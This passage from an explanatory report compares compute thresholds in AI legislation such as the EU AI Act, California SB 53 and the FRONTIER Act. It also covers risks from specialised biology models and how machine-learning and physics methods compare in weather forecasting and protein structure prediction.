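|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 | "significant generality" | Developers can rebut the presumption; the Commission can designate models and amend the threshold |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | "generality of output" | A state department makes yearly recommendations |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | The same | A state office can recommend changes |
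| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | The same | A state agency can recommend changes |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | 10^26 | The same | A federal official could raise the threshold but not lower it |

### Why the laws also require generality

A machine that performs 10^18 operations a second, roughly the speed of the Frontier supercomputer, completes 10^25 operations in about 116 days and 10^26 in about 3.2 years, whatever it is computing. The American texts count any "integer or floating-point operations", whether the numbers are 8 or 64 bits long. A long climate simulation would therefore meet the threshold if the number of operations were the only test.

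The word "trained" helps exclude climate simulations from the definition. A climate simulation calculates its results from equations, so running it is not training. But climate scientists also adjust uncertain quantities in the equations, such as those describing clouds, until the results match observations. This may take many runs, and a lawyer could argue that those runs are a kind of training.

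The requirement of generality gives a clearer answer. In the European definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* reprints, a general-purpose model "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The American texts apply only to a "foundation model". As AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) records, such a model must meet three conditions:

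- It is "trained on a broad data set".
- It is "designed for generality of output".
- It is "adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks".

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the Illinois bill and both federal texts contain the same three conditions. A climate simulation might meet the first if it has been adjusted enough to fit observations, but it clearly fails the other two.

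The European Commission uses a lower figure, 10^23 operations, only as an indication that a model is general-purpose, provided that it can also generate language, or images or video from text. The range of tasks the model can perform decides whether it qualifies. The Commission's guidelines give weather models as an example of models that are likely to fall outside the category, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes another example, a model that produces text and took more than 10^23 operations to train but can only transcribe speech. The Commission says that this model "is not actually a general-purpose AI model".

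The definitions of AI in these laws exclude much less. SB 53 defines an AI model as an "engineered or machine-based system" that can "infer" how to generate outputs, which is loose enough to include Weitzel's sundial. The June draft in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), was stricter. It defines a model by parameter values "calculated through a machine learning process on training data", which no simulation built purely from equations would have. The FRONTIER Act drops this wording and refers to the definition in a 2020 statute, so it relies on the three conditions for a foundation model to exclude simulations.

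Those conditions don't specify how many tasks make a "wide range", or whether a model that writes only computer code has general output. This ambiguity hardly matters for the chatbots that legislators had in mind, but it could matter for large scientific models that perform many tasks within one field.

### Too many models, or too few

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank affiliated with ITIF, sees no strong technical basis for either threshold. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 introduced the threshold of 10^26 operations when no model on the market had reached it. In February 2025, xAI's Grok 3 became the first to do so. The research group Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will exceed that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that opponents of the bill also warned that its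 definition could cover more companies than legislators intended.

The European threshold faces the same problem sooner. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 operations within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to a change.

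Having more models above the threshold is a problem only if the extra ones are not dangerous. A model that could help someone make a weapon doesn't become safer because a competitor releases a better one. Legislators worried about a fixed ability like this have little reason to raise the threshold as the industry advances. Raising it makes more sense if they are worried about the unknown abilities of the newest models. The laws mix these aims. The AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk by a fixed amount of harm: more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. But its yearly review is supposed to keep the definition of the models it covers at the "frontier of artificial intelligence development".

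Critics also suggest that the thresholds will miss dangerous models, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computation. If the amount needed halved every year, an ability that took 10^26 operations in 2025 would take 1.25 × 10^25 in 2028, far below the American threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) requires the responsible official to consider such efficiency gains, but allows the official only to raise the threshold. If small training runs became dangerous, Congress would have to pass another law.

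Distillation causes a similar problem. A developer trains a smaller model on examples produced by a large one, which can pass on much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the computation. When a developer modifies an existing foundation model, SB 53 counts the computation used in the original training run, so a fine-tuned copy keeps the original model's total. But a distilled model may count as a new model, with a total that starts from zero. The original RAISE Act had a provision covering distillation, but the amendments removed it.

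A training total also leaves out the computation that a model uses to answer. A model the size of Llama 3.1 405B performs about 810 billion operations for each token it writes. If its operator lets it write 50,000 tokens of reasoning before an answer instead of 500, the answer takes roughly a hundred times as much computation and may be much better, but the training total is the same. This is a serious weakness of the measure for models trained to reason at length, since what they can do depends partly on how much computation the operator allows.

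Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, object to defining systemic risk only by how advanced a single model's capabilities are. In finance, the term refers to failures that spread from one institution to others. By that standard, a modest model could cause more widespread harm than a huge model that few people use, if many employers or lenders relied on the modest one and so made the same mistake. Robodebt, a program that used no training computation, is an extreme example of harm at scale. But this is mainly an argument for adding rules about use, such as Colorado's, because a model that can help with a biological attack is still just as worth examining before release.

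### Training computation as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept many of these points. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call training computation "a very imperfect proxy for risk". Schuett is the same scholar who argued against using the term "artificial intelligence" in legislation. He and his colleagues compare three kinds of threshold:

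- A compute threshold identifies models that deserve a closer look. Its advantage is that developers can measure and forecast the number early.
- A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as giving effective help with a cyberattack. It tracks danger better, but someone has to test the model.
- A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. American aviation has one, under which failures that prevent safe flight and landing should occur at most once in a billion flight-hours.

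Risk thresholds would be ideal in theory, but Koessler and colleagues consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions. They recommend using computation to select models, then relying mainly on capability tests to decide what precautions to take.

California's instructions for its yearly review reflect the same practical concerns. Officials must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A capability test does badly on the first criterion because the model has to exist before anyone can test it. By then the developer may already be using it internally, and someone could have stolen it.

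The laws partly follow this two-step design. The AI Act lets a developer argue that a model above the computation threshold is not among the most capable. SB 53 requires large developers to set their own capability thresholds and assess their models against them, but a developer that finds no dangerous ability is still subject to the law.

This defence answers the complaint about harmless models much better than the complaint about missed ones. Developers waste money on tests and paperwork if the first step selects too many models, but a dangerous model that it misses never reaches the second step. The Commission can partly remedy this by designating models below 10^25, but only if they are general-purpose models. The state laws contain no comparable power, though California's legislators acknowledged that models "behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk" in future and that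 this might require another law.

FRONTIER's sponsors would narrow the first step by adding financial thresholds. A "large" developer would need more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. For a "very large" developer, the thresholds would be $5 billion and $10 billion. Revenue and spending are easy to audit, and the thresholds would exempt small companies. But a developer that found a cheap way to build a dangerous model would be less likely to meet them.

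### Specialised biology models

A threshold on training computation is most likely to miss models trained on biological data. These models learn from DNA or protein sequences much as language models learn from text, and scientists use them to predict the effects of mutations or to propose new proteins. Most can't hold a conversation, and they don't plan towards goals, so they are not mind-like systems. They could still help a skilled person make something harmful.

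Biden's 2023 order required developers to report to the government on any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, but lowered the threshold to 10^23 for models trained "using primarily biological sequence data", because biology models are much smaller. The order thus made the type of data part of the test, whereas the newer American laws require only that the data be broad.

The largest version of Evo 2, a model released in 2025 by the non-profit Arc Institute and its partners, has about 40 billion parameters and was trained on 9.3 trillion letters of DNA. Treating each letter as a token gives 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion, or about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. That is 22 times the order's biology threshold, but less than a quarter of the European threshold and about 2 per cent of the general American one. Many useful biology models are far smaller. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein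 structures, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, below even the biology threshold.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. California, New York, Illinois and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have since adopted its general threshold but not its biology one. All of their texts name help with biological weapons as a catastrophic risk, but they address that risk only in foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Evo 2 falls below that threshold. Its developers call it a "biological foundation model", and it can perform many tasks within biology, but it probably also lacks "generality of output" because it produces only DNA sequences.

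Federal policy has instead focused on the point where a design becomes physical material. In May 2025, Trump ordered officials to revise the framework for screening purchases of synthetic DNA. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, proposed that institutions with federal research funding buy only from suppliers that screen orders and customers. Screening has the advantage of applying to any design, whatever program produced it and however little computation was used to train that program. But researchers led by a team at Microsoft reported in *Science* in October 2025 that screening software had missed many AI-redesigned versions of known toxins. Updated software caught most of them.

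Assessments from 2025 and 2026 describe biological tools with limited but growing abilities. *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, concluded that existing tools could help design simple things such as toxins but could not design a new virus from scratch. In September 2025, scientists at the Arc Institute and Stanford University reported that they used Evo models to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and that some of the genomes worked in the laboratory. Bacteriophages don't infect people, and the scientists started from a small, well-studied one, so the result is weak evidence about human viruses. But it goes beyond what the National Academies described a few months earlier.

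RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, examined 57 leading tools for their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025). They placed 13 in the group of greatest concern, and 8 of those were fully open for anyone to download. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that only 3 per cent of 375 biological tools in one survey had any safeguards. These figures concern what the tools might contribute to misuse and don't measure how much a tool would help a particular person, who would still need laboratory skills and materials.

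The need for skill is a reason to worry more about general chatbots, which can explain things to a beginner. But a capable chatbot could also help a beginner use a specialised tool, and none of the American texts would require anyone to assess the tool itself.

Bringing back the figure of 10^23 would cover Evo 2 but leave out smaller tools, some of which may be more useful for causing harm. The choice of training data can also matter more than the amount of computation. Evo 2's developers, for example, left out viruses that infect animals and plants as a precaution, which barely changed the number of operations. Even if SB 53 used a lower number, its heaviest duties would still apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and universities and non-profit institutes build many of these tools.

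## Weather forecasting by physics and by learning

Weather models fall outside the laws on general-purpose AI because they perform only one kind of task, however much computation they use. Weather services have run them on computers since the 1950s and can check every forecast against what happened. Forecasting is therefore a good test of how far a science can advance with computing that does not resemble a mind. Since 2022, machine-learning models have also competed with physics simulations.

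### Forecasting from equations

Numerical weather prediction simulates the atmosphere using physical equations. Researchers usually take the system run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) as the benchmark. It divides the atmosphere into roughly 860 million boxes, each about 9 kilometres wide, in 137 layers. Each box has one value each for temperature, pressure, humidity and wind.

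The program needs starting values for every box, but most boxes contain no instrument. Forecasters therefore take a forecast they ran a few hours earlier and correct it with new observations, a procedure called data assimilation. Suppose the earlier forecast gives 14 degrees for some place and a thermometer there reads 16. If the forecast is typically wrong by one degree and the thermometer by half a degree, the thermometer gets four times the weight, and the estimate is (14 + 4 × 16) / 5 = 15.6 degrees. The real calculation adjusts the values for the whole atmosphere together. ECMWF (2025) reports using around 60 million observations, from satellites, aircraft, ships, buoys and ground stations.

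The program steps forward from these starting values a few minutes at a time, like the heated-rod program, until it reaches the day the forecasters want.

The approximate formulas for clouds and other small-scale processes have to work from each box's averages. A box with an average humidity of 80 per cent may still contain a cloud in one corner, but a rule that forms clouds only at 100 per cent would miss it.

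Small errors in the starting state grow quickly, so forecasters also run the program many times from slightly different starting states. The set of runs is called an ensemble. If 10 of 50 runs predict a storm over a city, the chance of a storm there is roughly 20 per cent.

This method has improved steadily for half a century. Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, put the gain at about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast is now about as good as a five-day forecast was ten years ago. They attribute the gain to a combination of better observations, data assimilation, physics and computers.

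### Steady gains from exponentially more computing

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, tried to measure how much computing power contributed to such progress in five fields. For each field they collected records of performance and of the computing power used, then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The slope gives the performance gain associated with each tenfold increase in computing power.

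| Field | Measure of performance | Gain with ten times the computing power | Variation explained | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 242 points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | Elo rating | 246 points | 49% | 104 |
| Weather | Error in US temperature forecasts three days ahead | 0.33°F smaller | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | Similarity to the real structure, from 0 to 100 | 6.7 points | 87% | 5 |
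| Oil exploration | BP's success rate in offshore exploratory drilling | 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

Elo ratings measure a player's strength, and a player rated 242 points above an opponent should win about 80 per cent of the points in their games. Oil companies use computers to simulate how shock waves travel through rock. The figures for BP leave out the downward trend that occurs over time as the easy sites run out. Weather forecasts explain 94 per cent of the variation three days ahead, but only 73 per cent seven days ahead.

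The fitted line for three-day temperature forecasts is approximately

error in °F = 5.0 − 0.33 × log₁₀(billions of operations a second)

A computer that performs a million billion operations a second is at 6 on the logarithmic scale, where the predicted error is about 3.0 degrees. That matches the actual error in 2017, down from 5.8 degrees in 1972. To reduce the error to 2.0 degrees, the US weather agency, NOAA, would need a thousand times as much computing power, which is 9 on the scale. NOAA's computing power grew by about 51 per cent a year, and at that rate the increase would take about 17 years. If computing stopped getting cheaper, the machine would also cost about a thousand times as much.

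Much of this demand for computation comes from resolution. Thompson and colleagues estimate that doubling the resolution takes eight times as much computation. By that rule, ECMWF's move from boxes 210 kilometres wide in 1979 to 9 kilometres in 2016 took about 12,700 times as much. Running an ensemble can multiply the computation by a further 50 to 100.

The percentages in the table describe correlations, and they probably overstate what computing power did by itself. Satellites and data assimilation improved over the same decades, so the share that the regression assigns to computers includes some of their effect. Thompson and colleagues accept that it also includes the effect of algorithms developed to use faster machines. Their best argument for a causal link is that NOAA scientists test it directly by running a model for longer than a real forecast would allow, and use any improvement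 to justify buying a faster computer. These tests are good evidence that more computing helps, but they don't establish that it produced 94 per cent of the improvement.

Thompson and colleagues also tested whether changes in computing power from one data point to the next were correlated with changes in performance. For weather, they found a clear relationship only for three-day forecasts, where a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 0.21 degrees. In chess, computing power explained only 3 per cent of the changes in performance. The test is harsh, they point out, because programmers need time to exploit new hardware. But they also cite an estimate that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer could have matched Kasparov, so better algorithms clearly mattered too.

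The protein figure is the least reliable. Only five of about 200 papers gave enough information to estimate the computing power used, and two of the five describe versions of AlphaFold that differed in design as well as computing power. A separate analysis kept the method fixed, using tests in which the Rosetta@home project calculated more candidate structures for each protein. Thompson and colleagues describe gains of 3 to 8 per cent per tenfold increase, but their published coefficients appear to imply gains of less than one point out of 100.

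Even a reliable trend like this describes only the methods in use at the time. Within a few years of the study, a different method changed how the accuracy of weather forecasts relates to computing power.

### Learning the next state

A weather model learned entirely from data is a neural network that usually predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead. A ten-day forecast therefore takes 40 steps, each starting from the previous prediction.

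The training data come from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather. Scientists produce it through data assimilation, which combines observations with a physics model's forecasts. Most learned models use ECMWF's reanalysis, ERA5. Most also need data assimilation to supply the starting state for each new forecast.

Such networks can be small. Lang and Magnusson's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* describes an ECMWF network with 229 million parameters, less than a thousandth as many as the largest Llama 3.1. ECMWF trained the network on ERA5 data for 1979 to 2017 and on eight years of starting states from its own forecasts.

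The earliest successful models produced forecasts that look too smooth because developers trained them to minimise squared error, which favours an average of the possible outcomes. If a storm is equally likely to pass north or south of a city, the average is a moderate wind on both sides, even though only one side will get the strong wind.

Newer models produce ensembles. GenCast, from Google DeepMind, starts from random noise and refines it into a plausible state of the atmosphere, so that different noise gives a different forecast. ECMWF's network adds noise inside the network and trains with a measure called the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS):

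score = average distance between forecasts and outcome − ½ × average distance between pairs of forecasts

A lower score is better. If two forecasts give 18 and 22 degrees and the outcome is 20, the score is 2 − 2 = 0. If both give 22, the score is 2 − 0 = 2. The subtracted term stops training from penalising a network for realistic disagreement among its forecasts.

### Learned forecasts in daily use

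ECMWF put its Artificial Intelligence Forecasting System (AIFS) into operation on 25 February 2025, alongside its physics model. The first version produced a single forecast. ECMWF reported that it beat leading physics models on many measures by up to 20 per cent and used about a thousandth of the energy to make a forecast. AIFS still depends on the physics system for its starting state, so that energy saving doesn't cover the whole process. An ensemble version with 51 forecasts followed on 1 July, and ECMWF (2025) described it as more than ten times faster than the physics system.

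According to ECMWF's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*, AIFS has errors 5 to 15 per cent lower than the physics model's for most variables, at ranges of up to 15 days. For rain and snow, AIFS gives up to one extra day of warning, about what the physics method gained per decade. Upgrades at the end of 2024 also gave the physics model its largest gain in skill in more than ten years.

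AIFS misses local detail because its grid boxes are about 30 kilometres wide, more than three times as wide as the physics model's. In April 2025, Storm Hans dropped as much as 446 millimetres of rain in 24 hours on parts of the southern Alps. Both ensembles underestimated the heaviest rain, and AIFS did so by more. Two weeks later, during a heatwave in France, AIFS came closer than the physics ensemble to the observed temperatures. Lang and Magnusson also found that the physics ensemble was better at forecasting wind speeds near the ground. AIFS sometimes predicts traces of rain in deserts where none falls.

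Results for tropical cyclones are similarly divided. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, compared ECMWF's physics ensemble with WeatherNext 2, a Google DeepMind model also known as FGN. For about 90 per cent of 41 storms in 2025, WeatherNext 2 assigned a higher probability to the storm's true position. But the peak winds it forecast were too weak, while those from the physics ensemble were within 10 per cent of the reference on average. The wind reference was ECMWF's starting state, which may have favoured ECMWF's model.

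The simulation applies equations to boxes of air, and the network turns one state of the atmosphere into the next. Neither is a mind-like system, since neither chooses actions or works towards a goal, and both can only predict the weather. Both have still improved forecasts a great deal, although weather is a favourable case. Physicists have known the main equations for more than a century, the observations go back decades, and forecasters learn within days whether they were right. A science without these advantages might gain much less from either method.

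### The dispute over record-breaking weather

A network that learns from past weather could fail when the weather goes beyond anything in its training data, a limit that the equations of physics don't have. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues tested for this failure in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (2026). For each place on land and each calendar month, they found the highest and lowest temperatures and the strongest wind in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017, then looked for later weather that broke these records. For 2020 alone, they counted 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although a single heatwave could set many records in neighbouring places.

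Zhang and colleagues compared ECMWF's high-resolution physics forecast with three learned models that also give a single forecast (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi). The learned models mostly had smaller errors over all days, but the physics model did better on record heat, cold and wind at nearly every forecast range. The learned models predicted too few records, and their forecasts fell further short the more the weather exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the learned models have "a structural extrapolation problem". They expected learned ensembles to share it because those train on the same history.

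Other researchers objected that a single forecast from a model trained on squared error is an average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40 degrees and tomorrow is equally likely to reach 37, 39 or 41. The best forecast by squared error is 39, so the model predicts no record. If the temperature reaches 41, the forecast is two degrees too low. This would happen even if the model had learned these probabilities exactly. An ensemble could instead give a one-in-three chance of a record.

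Testing only on record days creates another problem, known as the forecaster's dilemma. A forecaster who predicted 41 degrees every day would score perfectly on days that reached 41 and do badly on the rest. Zhang and colleagues knew of this problem, so they also counted false alarms and examined cases where both GraphCast and the physics model predicted a record. The physics model still performed better.

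Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, re-scored the single forecasts for 2020. They used the same statistical procedure to turn every model's forecasts into probabilities, then scored the probabilities of breaking monthly records on all days. GraphCast beat the physics model for every variable, type of record and range. But they fitted the procedure to the same data they used for scoring, so the result measures how much information the forecasts contained, including some that a forecaster could not have extracted at the time. In a related test on 2022, the physics model was best at short range.

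Two papers from October 2026 compared learned ensembles more directly with ECMWF's physics ensemble. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) tested GenCast and WeatherNext 2 on heat over land in 2022, up to five days ahead. One of their measures was the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with the outcome counted as 1 if a record is broken and 0 if it is not. Lower scores are better. A 30 per cent forecast scores 0.49 if the record is broken and 0.09 if it is not. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's score for records was 24 per cent better than the physics ensemble's, and GenCast's was 21 per cent better.

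The physics ensemble also missed more heat records completely. Between 39 and 45 per cent were hotter than all 50 of its forecasts, compared with 9 to 17 per cent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 per cent for GenCast. Twelve hours before London's heat record of 19 July 2022, all 50 physics forecasts were still too low.

These results depend partly on what counts as the true temperature. Wessel and colleagues mainly used ECMWF's starting states from 2022 as the truth, which contain 795,818 heat records by their definition. ERA5 contains 622,799, and only 317,268 appear in both. When they used ERA5 instead, the learned ensembles lost much of their advantage, and the physics ensemble had better Brier scores for records at some ranges. They therefore checked the forecasts against 5,778 weather stations. The learned ensembles again scored better, by 7 to 19 per cent for records at ranges of three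 to three and a half days. This is the strongest evidence in the paper, because the developers had not trained the models directly on the station readings.

Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four learned ensembles, including WeatherNext 2 and a small version of GenCast, on heat, cold and wind in 2022. They measured records against ERA5 up to 2021, the year WeatherNext 2's training data ended, so the records were new to that model. Wessel and colleagues measured records only against the years to 2017, so some of theirs may not have been new to the model.

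Using a version of the CRPS that counts only the part of a forecast beyond the old record, Van Velthoven and colleagues found these improvements over the physics ensemble two days ahead:

- For heat records, the four models were 18 to 34 per cent better.
- For cold records, they were 34 to 41 per cent better.
- For wind records, three models were 16 to 19 per cent better, but the small GenCast was 29 per cent worse.

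The learned models' advantage shrank at longer ranges, to between 2 and 10 per cent for heat at ten days. When the threshold was raised above the old heat records by twice the usual year-to-year variation in the monthly maximum, their advantage two days ahead grew to between 55 and 62 per cent. One would expect the advantage to shrink if the networks had a hard limit near the old records.

Two details weaken that last result. Only 28 observations went so far beyond the old heat records, and some of them probably belonged to the same heatwaves. Much of the gain also came from fewer false alarms. The physics ensemble predicted such extreme heat more than eight times as often as it occurred in ERA5, perhaps partly because its temperatures differ systematically from ERA5's. For the 28 observations, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were 18 per cent worse than the physics ensemble's by the ordinary CRPS.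 Avoiding false alarms is useful because people stop heeding warnings that prove wrong, but it is a different skill from predicting how hot a record day will be.

In their November review, Messori and colleagues still conclude that physics models forecast record-breaking weather better. The review formally covers 73 peer-reviewed studies and excludes preprints, so the October results did not count towards its conclusion. Nearly all the tests on record-breaking weather that it covers used single forecasts from models trained on squared error. For heat, the October papers are better evidence about current models because they compare ensembles with ensembles. For peak winds and cyclone strength, physics models have still performed better. Physics World (2026) reported that Zhang's group is now also testing learned ensembles and suspects that they have similar limits.

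These comparisons don't fully show whether a network can predict weather unlike any in its training data, because a record in one place may be ordinary elsewhere. GraphCast and AIFS predicted the 2024 rainfall in Dubai up to eight days ahead, although the rainfall was about twice the regional maximum in the training data. Messori and colleagues cite research that attributes this success to similar storms in other regions. In a stricter experiment, researchers trained FourCastNet without strong tropical cyclones, and it then predicted the most powerful ones poorly.

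### Combining the two methods

Forecasters can also combine physics and learning. Messori and colleagues found that such hybrids produced some of the largest and most consistent gains for extreme weather. One study of the July 2023 floods in northern China used a regional physics model, which needed another model to supply the weather at its edges. The regional model gave useful forecasts of 400 millimetres of rain three days ahead when paired with an American physics model, and 8.5 days ahead when paired with Pangu-Weather, a learned model.

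Other hybrids put a learned emulator inside the simulation. In South Korea's operational model, a neural network that replaced the radiation calculation ran up to 2,000 times faster than the original without significantly worsening forecasts of rain or temperature. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a component like this would probably not make the program an AI system.

Even a simple statistical model can correct much of what a simulation gets wrong. Wessel and colleagues fitted a linear regression for each place and range, using the physics ensemble's forecasts from 2018 and 2019:

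corrected temperature = a + b × ensemble average + a seasonal adjustment

They adjusted the spread of the forecasts in a similar way. In 2022, this cut the share of heat records that exceeded every forecast from 39–45 per cent to 9–16 per cent, about the same as for the learned ensembles. However, the corrected forecasts predicted nearly 40 per cent more records than occurred. Three days ahead, their Brier score for records was 14 per cent better than the original ensemble's, but still well short of GenCast's and WeatherNext 2's.

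## Protein structures by simulation and by learning

Like weather forecasters, biologists who study protein shapes can simulate the physics or train a neural network on known examples. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which are small molecules of 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a particular three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does, including which other molecules can attach to it.

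Scientists can easily read the order of a protein's amino acids from DNA, but finding its shape is much harder. In the laboratory, this can take months or years and cost $100,000 or more, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026). Since the 1970s, researchers have published structures for around 130,000 different proteins, less than 0.1 per cent of those whose sequences they know.

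A computer can't find a protein's shape by trying every possibility. The biophysicist Cyrus Levinthal pointed out in 1969 that a chain of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 possible shapes. At 10^13 shapes a second, checking them all would take about 3 × 10^26 years. Most small proteins fold within milliseconds to seconds, so folding can't be a random search.

### Simulating every atom

Molecular dynamics is a physics simulation that follows each atom of a protein and usually of the water around it. At every step, the program calculates the force on each atom from approximate formulas known as a force field. It then applies Newton's laws, which in their simplest form give:

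new velocity = old velocity + (force / mass) × length of step

new position = old position + new velocity × length of step

Each step simulates about a femtosecond (10^−15 seconds), because the fastest vibrations in a molecule take only around ten femtoseconds. Simulating a millisecond therefore takes 10^12 steps. If a computer needed a thousandth of a second for each step, the run would last about 32 years. Extra processors can divide up the atoms within a step, but they can't work on later steps, because each step starts from the result of the one before.

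The first protein simulation, in 1977, covered 8.8 picoseconds, or 8,800 steps of one femtosecond, according to *From Byte to Bench to Bedside* (2023). To simulate much longer times, the company D. E. Shaw Research built Anton, a supercomputer designed specifically for molecular dynamics. In *Atomic-Level Characterization of the Structural Dynamics of Proteins* (2010), Shaw, Maragakis and colleagues reported simulations on the scale of a millisecond. Those colleagues included John Jumper, later the first author of the AlphaFold 2 paper.

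A year later, *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold* (Lindorff-Larsen, 2011) described using Anton to simulate the folding of 12 small proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids. Eleven folded by themselves into their known shapes. The twelfth was unstable in the simulation, so the team replaced it with a related protein, which did fold. The main runs each simulated between 100 microseconds and 1 millisecond, about 8 milliseconds in total, and contained more than 400 folding or unfolding events. For eight of the proteins, the simulated shape differed from the experimental one by at most 2 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), about one and a half times the width of a carbon atom.

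The team could analyse the folding routes of 11 proteins in the simulations. Nine of them folded by essentially one route, and the chain usually took on its overall layout before most of the detailed contacts formed. The simulations are good evidence that a force field can fold small proteins, and they give information about the folding process that a finished structure doesn't contain.

However, the team had chosen proteins that fold unusually fast. Simulating a protein that takes a full second to fold would require 10^15 steps, and a longer chain has more atoms to calculate at each step. Anton 3, the latest version described in *From Byte to Bench to Bedside*, ran 460 times faster than general-purpose supercomputers on a system of 2.2 million atoms. Even so, *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* (Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi, 2021) reported that molecular dynamics could fold only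 proteins of up to about 80 amino acids from scratch.

### How AlphaFold 2 predicts a shape

AlphaFold 2, a neural network from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's final shape without simulating the folding. Its input includes related sequences from other organisms, lined up position by position (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). Suppose position 12 usually has a positive charge and position 80 a negative one, but in some species both charges are reversed. The two positions probably touch in the folded protein, so a change at one tends to survive only if the other changes too. According to *Starting at Go*, researchers were already turning to such correlations by around 2010 because physics alone wasn't accurate enough.

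The network keeps one table of the related sequences and another with an entry for every pair of positions in the chain. It repeatedly uses each table to update the other, with the help of attention, a mechanism also common in language models. For each position, the network computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. To update its description of position 12, for example, it compares that position's query with the keys of all the other positions. The better a key matches, the more of that position's value goes into the new description. Information from position 80 can therefore reach position 12 directly, although 67 amino acids lie between them.

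The network also updates the table of pairs in groups of three, because distances must be consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 6 from C, then A and C can be at most 11 apart.

The last part of the network produces the structure. It treats each amino acid as a separate block, starts all the blocks at the same point, and moves and turns them over several rounds until they form the protein. The result then goes back through the whole network to be refined. AlphaFold 2 also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is.

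DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on experimental structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, and on confident predictions that an earlier version of the network had made for other sequences. The developers built knowledge of geometry into the design, but the system applies a force field only at the end, to correct details such as impossible bond angles. Jumper and colleagues found that this correction didn't make the predictions more accurate.

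### The 2020 contest

Researchers test such programs in a contest called CASP, held every two years since 1994. The organisers send teams the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have recently determined, or soon will, but have not released. Teams usually have three weeks to submit predictions. Nobody can train a program on the answers, so the contest is a much better test than a developer's own examples.

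*Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement* defines the main score, GDT_TS, which runs from 0 to 100. Assessors lay the prediction over the experimental structure and calculate the percentage of amino acids (strictly, one carbon atom in each) within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their experimental positions. The score is the average of the four percentages, so 60, 80, 90 and 98 would give a score of 82. Assessors had long treated a score of 90 as equivalent to an experimental result.

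For the hardest proteins, those with no detectable relative of known structure, the best median score was about 40 in 2016. The first AlphaFold reached 59 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 reached 87 in 2020. AlphaFold 2's median across all the proteins was 92.4. Its typical error in the position of the chain was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best team. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that one assessor, who didn't yet know whose entry it was, thought the team was either "close to solving the folding problem or they cheated somehow".

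Faster computers alone are unlikely to explain so sudden a jump, which is another reason for caution about Thompson and colleagues' trend for protein prediction. AlphaFold 2 scored below 70 on five of roughly 100 proteins. Three of these were parts of larger complexes, which it had not been trained to predict. Laboratories had used nuclear magnetic resonance to determine the structures of the other two, and those experimental structures may have been less accurate.

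### From a final shape to motion

AlphaFold 2's rounds of refinement are not stages that a real chain passes through as it folds. Bouatta and colleagues compare the program to a powerful new experimental technique, which finds a structure without explaining how the protein folded. Anton's simulations showed how proteins fold, but only for a few small proteins.

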